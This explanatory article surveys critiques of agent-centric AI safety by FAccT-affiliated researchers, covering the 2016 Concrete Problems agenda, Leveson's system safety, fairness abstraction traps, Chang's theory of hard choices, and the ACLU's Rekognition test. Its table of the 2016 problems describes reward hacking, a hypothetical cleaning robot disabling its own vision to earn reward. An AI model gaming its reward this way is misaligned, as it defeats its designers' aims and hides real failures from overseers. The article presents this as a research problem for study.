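# System-safety critiques of AI safety from the fairness and accountability community, 2019–2023

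## What were the critics objecting to, and who were they?

Between 2019 and 2023, a small group of researchers argued that AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, had defined its subject too narrowly. They belonged to, or published alongside, the community around the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and two had worked at the AI Now Institute in New York. In their view, the field studied an artificial agent and the goal its designers gave it, but left out the people, organisations and rules around the agent, where much of the harm arose. They took their alternative from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around missiles and aircraft and treats safety as a property of the whole system.

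### The 2016 agenda

The critics argued most directly with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of research problems that six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016. Public discussion of AI risk then centred on superintelligent machines, but the six researchers wanted problems that people could experiment on with the machine learning of the day. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative, and described the new problems as minor at the time but important for future systems.

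They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a machine learning system because its designers specified the wrong objective function (the quantity the system works to maximise), took too little care over the learning process, or made some other error in implementing the machine learning. They also gave a looser definition, in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for that task produced harmful and unexpected results. Both definitions compare the outcome with what the designer intended.

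Amodei and colleagues sorted their five problems by where in the design process things go wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Where things go wrong | Problem | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| The designer wrote down the wrong objective | Negative side effects: the objective covers the task and ignores everything else | It knocks over a vase because that is the faster route |
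| The designer wrote down the wrong objective | Reward hacking: an easy trick earns the reward without doing the job | It earns reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision |
| The designer can judge behaviour correctly, but only at a cost too high to do it often | Scalable oversight: the system must behave well on few checks | It should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but can rarely ask the owner |
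| The objective is right, but the learning goes wrong | Safe exploration: trial and error can do lasting damage | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right, but the learning goes wrong | Robustness to distributional shift: conditions in use differ from those in training | It applies habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Their treatment of side effects illustrates the kind of solution they had in mind. A designer cannot list every object the robot might damage, but might instead penalise any change to its surroundings by subtracting from its reward the distance *d*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s*<sub>0</sub>) between the room's present and initial states. A robot trained this way would resist every change, including those that other people make. A better version compares the future that follows from the robot's actions with the future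 that would follow if it did nothing, so that the robot is not penalised for changes that would have happened anyway. But doing nothing is not always harmless (the robot may be carrying a heavy box), and the result depends on how the designer measures the state of the room. A spinning fan, for example, can count as constant or as constantly changing.

All of this work adjusts the agent's objective or training. Such research can be called agent-centric AI safety, because it locates the safety problem in an artificial agent's objective, training or behaviour. Amodei and colleagues also considered the people an agent affects. They observed that a side effect everybody likes does not need to be prevented, so the real aim is to avoid harming other people's interests. They suggested having the agent work out what people want, though they thought practical systems that could do this were a long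 way off. This suggestion belongs to value alignment, the project of building AI systems whose objectives match what people want or value. It leaves open what the agent should do when the people affected want incompatible things, the question the critics would press hardest.

Two other remarks in the agenda help explain the quarrel. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but set it aside as a different class of problem. They also expected more danger from machines that act directly on the world. Systems that only make a recommendation to a human user, such as speech systems, had in their view "relatively limited potential to cause harm". Fairness researchers, meanwhile, were studying recommendations with much higher stakes, such as the risk scores that judges read before deciding whether to release a defendant.

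### The critics

FAccT first met in New York in 2018 as FAT*. It took its present name in January 2020, according to a later revision of ACM FAccT's *Strategic Plan* (2019). The conference draws on law, the social sciences, the humanities and education as well as computer science and statistics. The call for its 2021 meeting, on ACM FAccT's *Important Dates* page, asked for critical work on the core assumptions of computational systems and proposals for alternative designs and policies. The AI Now Institute has a similar outlook. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017 to study the social implications of AI, and its original themes included "safety and infrastructure", according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*.

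Roel Dobbe, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Yonatan Mintz are three of the four people who wrote most of the texts at issue. Dobbe trained as a control engineer in Delft and Berkeley. According to his TU Delft profile, he was a postdoctoral researcher at AI Now from 2018 to 2020, and he then joined Delft's faculty of technology, policy and management. Raji had audited commercial products. Her RegLab profile lists work with the Algorithmic Justice League, which exposes bias in deployed AI, with Google's Ethical AI team and with AI Now. Mintz is an industrial and systems engineer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

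Thomas Krendl Gilbert's position makes it hard to separate the critics from value alignment researchers. Gilbert worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, one of the main centres of research on value alignment, so one of the sharpest criticisms of value alignment came partly from inside a laboratory that worked on it. In a news item titled *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), CHAI announced that a conference had accepted the critique and called Gilbert its machine ethics researcher. CHAI (2021) later congratulated Gilbert on a doctorate in machine ethics and epistemology.

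Dobbe states the critics' objection most clearly in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which argues that work following the 2016 agenda puts most of its emphasis on a system's mathematical formulation (its objective, input data and parameters) and so does not deal comprehensively with how people use the system or how it interacts with its surroundings. The critics built three arguments around this complaint: that mathematics cannot settle what counts as safe, that the 2016 problems leave out much of what caused real accidents, and that hazards arise in institutions and conditions of use as well as in models.

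### System safety

The engineering tradition behind these arguments dates from the American missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. Their engineers found that standard safety techniques missed problems at the interfaces between components until it was too late. Investigators traced a large share of the early aerospace accidents to deficiencies in design, operations and management. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, gives this history in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the book the AI critics drew on most.

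In system safety, an accident is an event that brings an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident once worst-case conditions around it occur. For example, a car travelling at motorway speed two metres behind a lorry is in a hazardous state. On most days nothing will happen, but if the lorry brakes hard, the car will hit it, and that collision is the accident. The driver can control the gap but not the lorry, which is why safety engineers concentrate on hazards. Dobbe points out that this definition of a hazard restricts attention to states the system should never be in, and so gives designers more freedom to design them out.

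A safety constraint, such as a minimum gap between vehicles, is a limit on behaviour that keeps a system out of hazardous states. Constraints have to be enforced, in this case by the driver, the people who write the traffic code, the police, and perhaps an automatic braking system. These controllers, together with the feedback on whether they are succeeding, make up the safety control structure. Each controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a picture of what it controls, which engineers call its process model. A driver who believes the road is dry when it has iced over has a wrong process model, and may follow too closely even while trying to drive safely.

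Safety also differs from reliability, which is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A driver who brakes too late hits the car in front even if the brakes work perfectly, while a car that will not start on cold mornings is unreliable but safe as it sits on the driveway. Leveson's best-known example of reliable parts in an unsafe whole is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft extended its landing legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which were normal and expected. The software treated the signals as touchdown, as its requirements prescribed, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. No component had failed, but the designers had not accounted for how the legs and the software would interact.

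A mechanic with the brakes on a workbench can find out how reliable they are, but not whether the car is safe, because that also depends on the speed, the following distance, the road and the driver. Safety is in this sense an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact. *Engineering a Safer World* makes the same point with a valve in a chemical plant, whose "safety" means nothing until one knows what the valve connects to. Leveson concedes in a footnote that the contrast with reliability is slightly overdrawn, since heat or magnetic interference can change how reliable a component is too, but this doesn't undermine the claim about safety. Applied to AI, the claim implies that a developer who tests a model by itself learns something like how reliable it is, but not whether the system it becomes part of is safe.

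"Accident" thus has two meanings in this debate, and they differ less than the critics sometimes suggest. Amodei and colleagues also recognise that a machine can cause harm by doing exactly what it was specified to do, since a wrong objective is the first category on their list. But they look for the fault in the objective, the learning process or the implementation. A system safety engineer would also examine the staff who act on the output, the managers who approved the release and the regulator who had no information. The 2016 definition begins from the designer's intention. Leveson's *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses "as identified by the system stakeholders", so a system can do everything its designer intended and still be unsafe.

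### The abstraction traps

Fairness researchers had meanwhile reached a similar position without drawing on missile engineering. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), presented at that year's conference in Atlanta, criticised the field's own attempts to build fairness into machine learning models by mathematical means. Computer scientists learn early to use abstraction, which means treating a system as a black box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The paper argued that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as courts and labour markets, so calling a piece of software fair in isolation is a category error. It named five traps that this error leads to.

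The framing trap is the failure to model the entire system over which fairness is supposed to hold. For example, the makers of a tool that scores defendants by their risk of not appearing in court might guarantee that, at certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. The guarantee covers the scores, but what matters to defendants is whether a judge releases them, sets bail or detains them. Earlier studies that Selbst and colleagues cite found that judges do not follow such scores consistently. If a judge overrides the tool more often for some kinds of defendant than for others, the guarantee may be worthless even though the software performs as promised.

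Designers fall into the portability trap when they carry a tool from one social setting to another where it misleads or does harm. Programmers value reusable code, and the same classification method can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work. Selbst and colleagues compare such tools to French-designed generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people paid for electricity.

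Their formalism trap, the assumption that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of fairness, is the closest to the later dispute over AI safety. Journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, violated one measure of fairness, equal error rates across groups. Its developer, Northpointe, answered that the score was equally accurate across groups. When such definitions conflict, there is no purely mathematical way to choose between them. Formulas based on outcomes also fail to capture the procedural side of fairness. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical.

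Designers can also fall into the ripple effect trap, which is overlooking how a new tool changes the institution that adopts it. A dangerousness score is relevant to only one of at least seven traditional reasons for punishment, but judges who see it at every sentencing may come to give that reason more weight than rehabilitation or deterrence. The last trap is the solutionism trap, which is failing to notice that the best solution may not involve technology. Designers who start from the software and gradually consider more of its context never ask whether to build it.

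The paper makes an argument and presents no new data. It draws on the courtroom example and on older research in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies shape one another. It takes the term "sociotechnical system" from that field, where it means technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build it, run it and feel its effects. Selbst and colleagues admit the obvious practical difficulty that a designer who included everything would lose the benefit of abstraction altogether. They ask only that the boundary enclose at least one technical and one social element. System safety has a more usable rule, under which designers include the accident-related conditions over which they have some control.

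Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) brought the argument about abstraction into AI safety later the same year. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, the first preprint of their critique, they cited the traps and discussed the fairness researchers alongside those working on existential risk, the danger of irreparable harm to civilisation. They saw agreement emerging in both groups that technical methods alone could not formalise values such as safety or fairness.

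### The main texts by date

- **June 2016.** Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- **January 2019.** Selbst and colleagues present the abstraction traps at FAT* in Atlanta.
- **November 2019.** Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz release the preprint of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society accepts it for its 2020 meeting.
- **2020.** Raji and Dobbe write a short re-reading of the 2016 agenda against real incidents, for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR. It reaches the preprint server arXiv only in December 2023, which is why many readers know it as Raji and Dobbe (2023), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*.
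- **June 2021.** The journal version of the hard choices argument, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, makes explicit use of Leveson's account of safety as an emergent property.
- **January 2022.** Dobbe completes *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter that applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. A one-page version appears at FAccT that June.
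- **June 2022.** At FAccT in Seoul, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue from a review of 283 reported failures that many deployed AI products simply do not work, and that debates about ethics and alignment tend to assume they do. Selbst, the first author of the paper on abstraction traps, is among the co-authors.

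## Why did the critics say mathematics cannot settle what counts as safe?

Before engineers can make a system safe, somebody has to decide what "safe" means for it. In machine learning, that decision becomes part of the specification, the formal statement of the system's objective, its inputs and its model of the environment. In the 2021 journal version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe and colleagues argued that safety is vague in a way no specification can remove, so the people a system affects have to deliberate about what counts as safe. This conclusion is easier to defend than some of the steps in their argument.

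### Vagueness

Words without an obvious cut-off, such as "safe", give rise to what philosophers call the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet after enough removals only one grain remains, and one grain is not a heap. Similarly, a safe gap between a car and a lorry stays safe if it shrinks by a centimetre, but if it keeps shrinking, the bumpers eventually touch. An engineer programming an automatic brake must still enter a number.

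Dobbe and colleagues took three views of such cases from the philosopher Ruth Chang and matched each to a way of making AI safe.

Epistemicists hold that a sharp boundary exists but we don't know where it lies, so more information might reveal it. Dobbe and colleagues saw a similar assumption in preference learning, in which a machine observes what people do and infers a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much people want them. They objected that behaviour is often a poor guide for designers. There may be too little behavioural data to show what people want, and collecting more raises worries about surveillance and manipulation.

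Ontic incomparabilists think that even someone who knew every fact about the universe would have no reason to say that sand becomes a heap at one grain rather than the next. Applied to ethics, their view is that no scheme could ever rank all human values. The corresponding practice is refusal, which means rejecting a specification outright, as the scholar Luke Stark did when he compared facial recognition to plutonium. Dobbe and colleagues doubted that refusal alone could show what a more just arrangement would look like.

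Semantic indeterminists hold that a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about how to use it. Persians and Romans could set different thresholds for a "heap" of sand without disagreeing about the sand itself. Dobbe and colleagues placed much of FAccT's own work in this category, including its many mathematical definitions of fairness and its tools for reducing bias, which companies use to show that outcomes are equitable across groups. This approach falls into the formalism trap because a metric captures only one of the things people mean by "fairness". To address the others, developers would also have to learn what people want and let them refuse. The critics found the same gap in the European Union's draft AI law, which left the precise technical solutions to standards, other specifications or the provider's discretion.

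These pairings are loose. An engineer can find preference learning useful without believing in hidden boundaries. A campaigner may reject facial recognition because its harms plainly outweigh its benefits, but an incomparabilist would deny that the two can be compared. The critics also reclassified one of their own examples, Mark Zuckerberg's bet that a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about. Dobbe and colleagues used it to illustrate semantic indeterminacy in their 2019 preprint and epistemicism two years later. Even so, each practice collects one sort of evidence (people's choices, their objections, or statistics about outcomes), and a designer cannot learn from any of it how much weight to give the rest.

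### Parity

Chang's three views were originally about difficult comparisons, such as whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argued that supporters of all three wrongly assume that if two things can be compared, then one is better or they are equally good. Chang proposed a fourth possibility, that the two are on a par.

The case for it starts with the small-improvement argument. Suppose someone is choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, and judges after careful thought that neither is better. If the two were equally good, then adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary, which improves the legal career, would make it better than philosophy. Yet it seems reasonable to say that it doesn't. In that case the two careers were never equal, and since neither was better, none of the three usual relations (better,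 worse or equal) holds between them.

The same steps create a problem for any system that maximises a score. Let *A* be the legal career, *A*+ the improved version, *B* the philosophical career, and *u* a function that gives each option a number.

1. Neither *A* nor *B* is better, so *u*(*A*) = *u*(*B*).
2. *A*+ is better than *A*, so *u*(*A*+) > *u*(*A*).
3. It follows that *u*(*A*+) > *u*(*B*), which makes *A*+ better than *B*.

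The person choosing accepts the first two judgements and rejects the third. No assignment of numbers can reproduce all three responses, however much data an engineer collects. Chang (2005) proves in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that parity also rules out representing each option's value by an interval.

One objection is that one career really is better and the chooser just doesn't know which. Chang replies with the example of someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. This person may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea but not better than the coffee. It's hard to see what further fact could correct them. A sceptic might accept the argument for drinks but deny it for careers or justice, where a person's own verdict doesn't settle the matter. Chang responds with an appointments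 committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for that conclusion, and a sceptic would have to explain why careful people keep making the same error. Disputes about AI safety are more like the committee's problem than the coffee drinker's, though the parties usually have far less evidence. Many of these disputes probably involve a good deal of ignorance, which research could reduce.

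The argument so far does not rule out that law and philosophy are incomparable. To rule it out, Chang imagines a line of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo to a hack named Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that a small change in one respect can't make comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. Her argument resembles the heap paradox, and Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argued that it relies on the vagueness of "comparable" and that Chang's defence blocks only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine it. Whether parity exists therefore remains in dispute. The dispute matters less for the critics of AI safety, because a single score misrepresents the choice whether the options are on a par or incomparable.

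Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) explains parity by the difference in value between two options. If one dessert tastes better than another, the difference has some size and favours the better one. If they taste equally good, the difference is zero. Lemon sorbet and apple pie may be delicious in such unlike ways that the difference between them is real but favours neither, which puts them on a par. Chang calls a choice between such options a hard choice. A rational person can toss a coin between equals, but Chang thinks doing so doesn't do justice to a hard choice.

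Chang also denies that such choices are cases of vagueness, which is a problem for the critics who introduced them that way. If the rules of a game force two players to sort Herbert, who has some hair but not much, as "bald" or "not bald", each may decide by tossing a coin, and they have no real disagreement if they sort him differently. But two people who differ over whether it is morally better to keep a promise or to make many others very happy do have a real disagreement, and they can argue about it. If safety were merely vague, an engineer could pick any number within the borderline range and nobody would have grounds to complain. Dobbe and colleagues wanted to show that the people affected do have grounds to complain, so their conclusion depends on parity and is not supported by the example of the heap of sand.

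### From one person's choice to a political conflict

In Chang's account, people resolve hard choices by committing to an option. Someone who commits to the financial security of a legal career gains a new reason to choose law. Another person in the same position may commit to the excitement of philosophy, and neither has made a mistake. Over a lifetime, such commitments help make people who they are.

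Dobbe and colleagues acknowledged that Chang had developed these ideas for a single agent or authority. They adapted the ideas to a setting with many stakeholders, meaning everyone involved in a system or affected by it. Stakeholders differ in interests and power, and may not agree on what problem the system should solve. The critics concluded that hard choices in AI are inherently political.

Parity can also arise in choices that affect many people. One of Chang's own examples is which of two ways of distributing goods is more just. But most conflicts between stakeholders don't look like parity. A police department may consider a face recognition system clearly better than none, while residents who fear being misidentified consider it clearly worse. Neither side finds the options hard to rank. More measurement will not necessarily settle this conflict either, because someone has to decide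 whose ranking counts and how much.

Chang's remedy, commitment, doesn't carry over to developers' choices. In *Hard Choices* commitments are "solo activities of the will" that need no recognition from anyone else, unlike promises, which another person must accept. Dobbe and colleagues define a commitment as a pledge that developers make to stakeholders, which Chang would call a promise. A developer's sincere commitment to a design does not give the people who will bear its harms a reason to accept it. To fill this gap, the critics turned to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who treats dissent in a democracy as feedback that a law or policy needs changing. Their political conclusion rests on Anderson at least as much as on Chang, and it would hold even if parity did not exist.

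Chang has since applied the idea directly to AI. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes a February 2025 talk in which Chang spoke of two fundamental mistakes about human values in AI design. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview, links the alignment problem to the assumption, common in ethics, law and economics, that one of two values must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. Some of this work focuses on individual choices. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes an app under development that identifies whether a user faces a hard choice, goes through the values at stake and draws out commitments that could resolve it. Such an app might help someone choose a career, but it would not settle whether a city should buy face recognition.

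### What changed between 2019 and 2021

The critics revised their argument considerably between the preprint and the journal article. In the 2019 preprint, they called Chang's position "intuitive comparability". Their example was a dieter who can choose sensibly between a banana and a doughnut although nutrition and taste share no unit of measurement. This is weaker than parity, because one of the options is better for a dieter. They also borrowed Chang's idea that the will can create reasons, and equated those reasons with the new development criteria that a team must specify when communities clash. They gave developers the duty to mediate such clashes and proposed virtues for them to cultivate. Their main illustration was a dispute between Amazon and civil liberties campaigners over the face recognition product Rekognition.

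By 2021 Dobbe and colleagues had replaced "intuitive comparability" with "parity" and dropped the idea of reasons created by the will. In place of those reasons they used feedback, an idea from cybernetics, the study of how systems respond to information about the results of their own actions. They redefined dissent as deliberate feedback that falls outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the agreement on which a specification rests. On this account a specification is always provisional, and complaints from the people affected help developers correct it. They kept the virtues, but recast them as kinds of judgement that a team needs at each stage of development. But they also warned in their June 2021 preprint against expecting too much of the developer, who works within a hierarchy, in an industry where a few companies control most of the infrastructure.

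This made the argument's treatment of power more realistic and brought it closer to system safety, in which controllers also depend on feedback. It also made the philosophy less important, because a company can set up a complaints channel without taking a view on whether values are comparable.

### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

The revision also sharpened the distinction behind the case against preference learning. The 2019 version called the whole problem "normative uncertainty". The 2021 version limited that term to features of the environment that an agent must learn to behave well, and used "normative indeterminacy" for situations with no prior standard or consensus to learn.

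Observation can reveal a rule only if one already exists. A driver in an unfamiliar country can learn which side of the road to use by watching traffic for a few minutes. But when a company sends the first delivery robots onto a city's pavements, watching won't show whether a robot should wait for a pedestrian with a pushchair or may expect the pedestrian to step aside, because nobody has made that rule yet. The residents could create one through argument, complaints, habit or a by-law. Once the robots are running, people will also adjust to them, so the behaviour a robot observes will partly result from how its makers programmed it.

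Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI, set out the best-known version of preference learning in three principles, which Dobbe and colleagues quote. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. This approach is appealing because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them and to accept correction.

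Indeterminacy would limit every part of Russell's scheme. Maximising requires a ranking, and where options are on a par, there is no single best one. The uncertainty Russell describes is about preferences people already have, so learning helps only if those preferences exist. People's behaviour under present arrangements may reveal little about what they would accept under new ones.

Suppose such a learner watched the person make many choices like the one between law and philosophy, and the person took each option about half the time, with or without the extra $1,000. A learner that allows for some randomness in human choices would conclude that the options are nearly equal, with the better-paid legal career slightly ahead, and it would predict the person's choices well. But if it had to choose for the person and maximised that estimate, it would pick law every time, even though the person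 has no preference between the two.

The critique has limits. For many tasks, people already have settled preferences or clear rules, and a machine that learns them will do better than one that works from a designer's guess. Preference learning is also only part of value alignment. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), defining values as preferences is one prominent approach, and "human values" remains a notoriously imprecise term.

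### The replies

Supporters of value alignment can answer that an agent need not presume to know which moral view is correct. William MacAskill's work on moral uncertainty, which the critics discuss under epistemicism, concerns exactly this situation. In one simple version the agent assigns each moral view *i* a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, asks how choiceworthy option *A* is according to that view, *c<sub>i</sub>*(*A*), and adds up the results:

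*C*(*A*) = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* *c<sub>i</sub>*(*A*)

This answers the crude complaint that alignment researchers treat values as known. An agent could also give some probability to the view that two options are on a par. But the formula requires a number for every view, and no number is suitable for a view on which the options are on a par. The formula also does not determine who should set the probabilities when the people affected hold different moral views.

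A more technical reply is that mathematicians don't need complete rankings. Decision theory's standard axiom of completeness requires that, of any two options, one is better or they are equal. Theorists who drop it can describe a person who neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, concedes that some of the most sophisticated AI designs already allow for uncertainty, incompleteness and indeterminacy (by which Chang means vague concepts, not the lack of consensus that worried Dobbe and colleagues). Chang objects that a machine may properly toss a coin in all these cases but not in a hard choice.

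Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, a paper for FAccT's 2026 meeting, examines how well the reply works in practice. Engineers who want a system to pursue several objectives have two basic methods. They can combine the objectives into one weighted score, which assumes completeness, or compute the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved in one respect without a loss in another. The front leaves options unranked, but it does not distinguish hard choices from others. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both lie on a Pareto front, since each is better in some respect, and nobody would find that choice hard. Equally good options can lie on it too. Wang concludes that agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices, though he treats large language models separately, because they can at least generate a statement that a choice is hard.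 Mathematics can therefore describe hard choices, and the critics would overstate their case if they denied it, but describing a hard choice does not settle it.

The most practical reply is that a system has to act. A driverless car, for example, cannot suspend judgement at a junction. Wang writes that its planning software typically scores the possible paths at every time step by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and takes the best. Chang allows for cases where a decision cannot wait, accepting in a footnote that people may settle a hard choice by stipulation if they must decide instantly or see the world destroyed. According to Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), the car could not commit itself in Chang's sense anyway, because fully autonomous robots cannot exercise the power to create reasons. Somebody must therefore impose a ranking in advance. Dobbe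 and colleagues accept this, since they define the purpose of deliberating over a hard choice as making the options technically commensurable. The remaining dispute is over who imposes the ranking, and whether anyone else can see it and object.

Wang's account of liver transplants shows how a single weight can decide who gets a liver. One possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the hospital. Suppose, with invented figures, that one patient has an urgency score of 40 and is 1,000 kilometres away, while another scores 34 and is 200 kilometres away. With a penalty of one point per 200 kilometres, the first patient ranks higher, by 35 to 33, but with one point per 100 kilometres, the second does, by 32 to 30. The arithmetic is correct in both cases but cannot show which penalty is right.

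Bertsimas and colleagues, whose study Wang discusses, simulated hundreds of such policies on historical American data. For each, they calculated total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances and how sick the recipients were. Mathematics could contribute to the value dispute by identifying policies that did worse than some alternative on every measure, which could be discarded without ethical debate. The researchers set out what each remaining policy would sacrifice and left the choice to the policy community. In a driverless car, by contrast, engineers usually set the weights by adjusting them until the car performs well in test scenarios. They have months to do this, so the car's need to act within a fraction of a second does not explain why so few other people take part. The car distributes risk by these weights on every journey, although Wang observes that nobody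 claims they express a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute it.

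## What would a developer do differently when facing a hard choice?

Engineers who set a driverless car's weights in private make decisions that affect other road users. The framework that Dobbe and colleagues proposed in 2021 would have developers look for such decisions at every stage, present them to the people affected, and revise the design when those people object. It divides development into a cycle of four practices, each with its own dilemma, so problems in use can lead a team to revisit its first assumptions.

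| Practice | What the team decides | Dilemma | Judgement it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical specification | What the system is for, whom it serves and who has a say | Inclusion or resolution: hearing enough people, or settling on requirements the team can meet | Solidarity: giving stakeholders an active part in the specification |
| Featurization | What the model can represent | Leaving features out, or modelling them wrongly | Context discernment: ruling out features that work but don't belong |
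| Optimization | How to tune the system and when to call it safe | Verification or validation: testing against the specification, or testing in use | Stewardship: spending limited effort on what matters most to stakeholders |
| Integration | How people oversee the running system | Exit or voice: letting people leave, or letting them change it | Public accountability: keeping both routes open |

Dobbe and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual, and their 2021 article includes no case of a team that used it. But the dispute over Amazon's Rekognition, which they followed through design, training and deployment in their 2019 preprint, also fits the four practices.

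### The test on Congress

Rekognition turns each face in a photograph into a list of numbers, compares two such lists and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* explains that the software does not decide whether two photos show the same person. Customers can treat any score above a threshold they choose as a match, leave the decision to their staff, or combine the two.

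In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which was campaigning against police use of the service, tested it for $12.33. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it for every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people in the photos. People of colour made up nearly 40 per cent of the false matches but 20 per cent of Congress.

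Amazon's Matt Wood replied the next day in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). He did not dispute the count, which he gave as 28 out of 535, but objected to the confidence threshold. He wrote that the default of 80 per cent suited many general uses, but that police should use at least 99 per cent and treat a match as only one piece of evidence.

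In the 2019 preprint, Dobbe and colleagues incorrectly wrote that the ACLU used the arrest photos to train Rekognition. Snow and Wood both describe a database that the ACLU built and then searched. Training would have changed the model's internal parameters, but AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe the service as pre-trained, and customers who add photos only give it more faces to compare. The error shifts responsibility, because if the ACLU had trained the model, Amazon could have blamed the false matches on the ACLU's data. Amazon had trained the model and chosen the default threshold, while the ACLU supplied the photos and kept that threshold.

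### Deciding what the system is for

In sociotechnical specification, the team works out whose problem the system should solve, who will run it, who will bear its effects and how all these people will settle their disagreements. Including more people makes the specification more legitimate but harder to turn into workable requirements. Dobbe and colleagues argue that the team must resolve in advance any disagreement that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and leave the rest for stakeholders to work out based on their own concerns.

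Amazon sold Rekognition as a general service and left the purpose to its customers. A family sorting holiday photos and a sheriff looking for a suspect could use the same software with the same default threshold. AWS's later guidance separates two broad uses and gives 95 as an example threshold for checking identities and 80 for finding known people in photos and videos. But the people most exposed to a police search, those in the arrest photos and the strangers who resemble them, are not Rekognition's customers.

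According to a timeline from the ACLU (2018), the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, warned Amazon in February 2017 that the ACLU might see their work together as "the government getting in bed with big data". A developer who followed the framework would have responded to that warning by writing a separate specification for police use and involving residents and defence lawyers before the first search.

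### Choosing what the model can represent

A team can leave out of its model something that people would want to argue about, which Dobbe and colleagues call underfeaturizing. It can also represent something in a way that shuts out their objections, which they call misfeaturizing. Adding features does not always solve the problem, because a more complex model is harder to train and explain, and the extra data may intrude on privacy.

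Rekognition's score reflects only how alike two faces look, not whether the police dropped the charges against the person in the arrest photo. A developer could add court records, or the person's age and last known address, which might reduce false matches but would also build a fuller file on everyone in the database. In the preprint, Dobbe and colleagues described Amazon as choosing between hard-coding limits on how customers may use the algorithm and letting the algorithm extract whatever signals make it most accurate. Accuracy figures can't settle that choice, because the limits would also rule out some accurate searches.

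### Testing the system and setting the threshold

Dobbe and colleagues call the dilemma in optimization "verification or validation". It arises because a team has limited time and money for the two kinds of testing. Engineers normally verify a system by checking that they built it right, meaning to its specification, and validate it by checking that they built the right system, meaning one that serves its purpose in use. Both versions of the paper swap these questions, putting "was the right system built" under verification and "was the system built right" under validation. Most of the paper's other questions follow normal usage. For example, the 2021 version puts conformity to the specification under verification, and safe behaviour around people and other systems under validation.

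Amazon's defence was mainly about verification, since it held that Rekognition performs as intended at the recommended setting. The ACLU's test was closer to validation, since it showed what a customer who never changed the default setting would get.

Several later tests used higher thresholds. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes Wood on Amazon's rerun of the ACLU's test, and AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* describes another test from early 2019. Comparitech, a consumer-technology site, tried the software on American and British politicians.

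| Threshold | Test | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Snow: 535 members of Congress against 25,000 arrest photos | 28 people |
| 90% | Comparitech: 1,959 politicians against four sets of 25,000 arrest photos | 12 people |
| 95% | Comparitech: the same politicians and photos | None |
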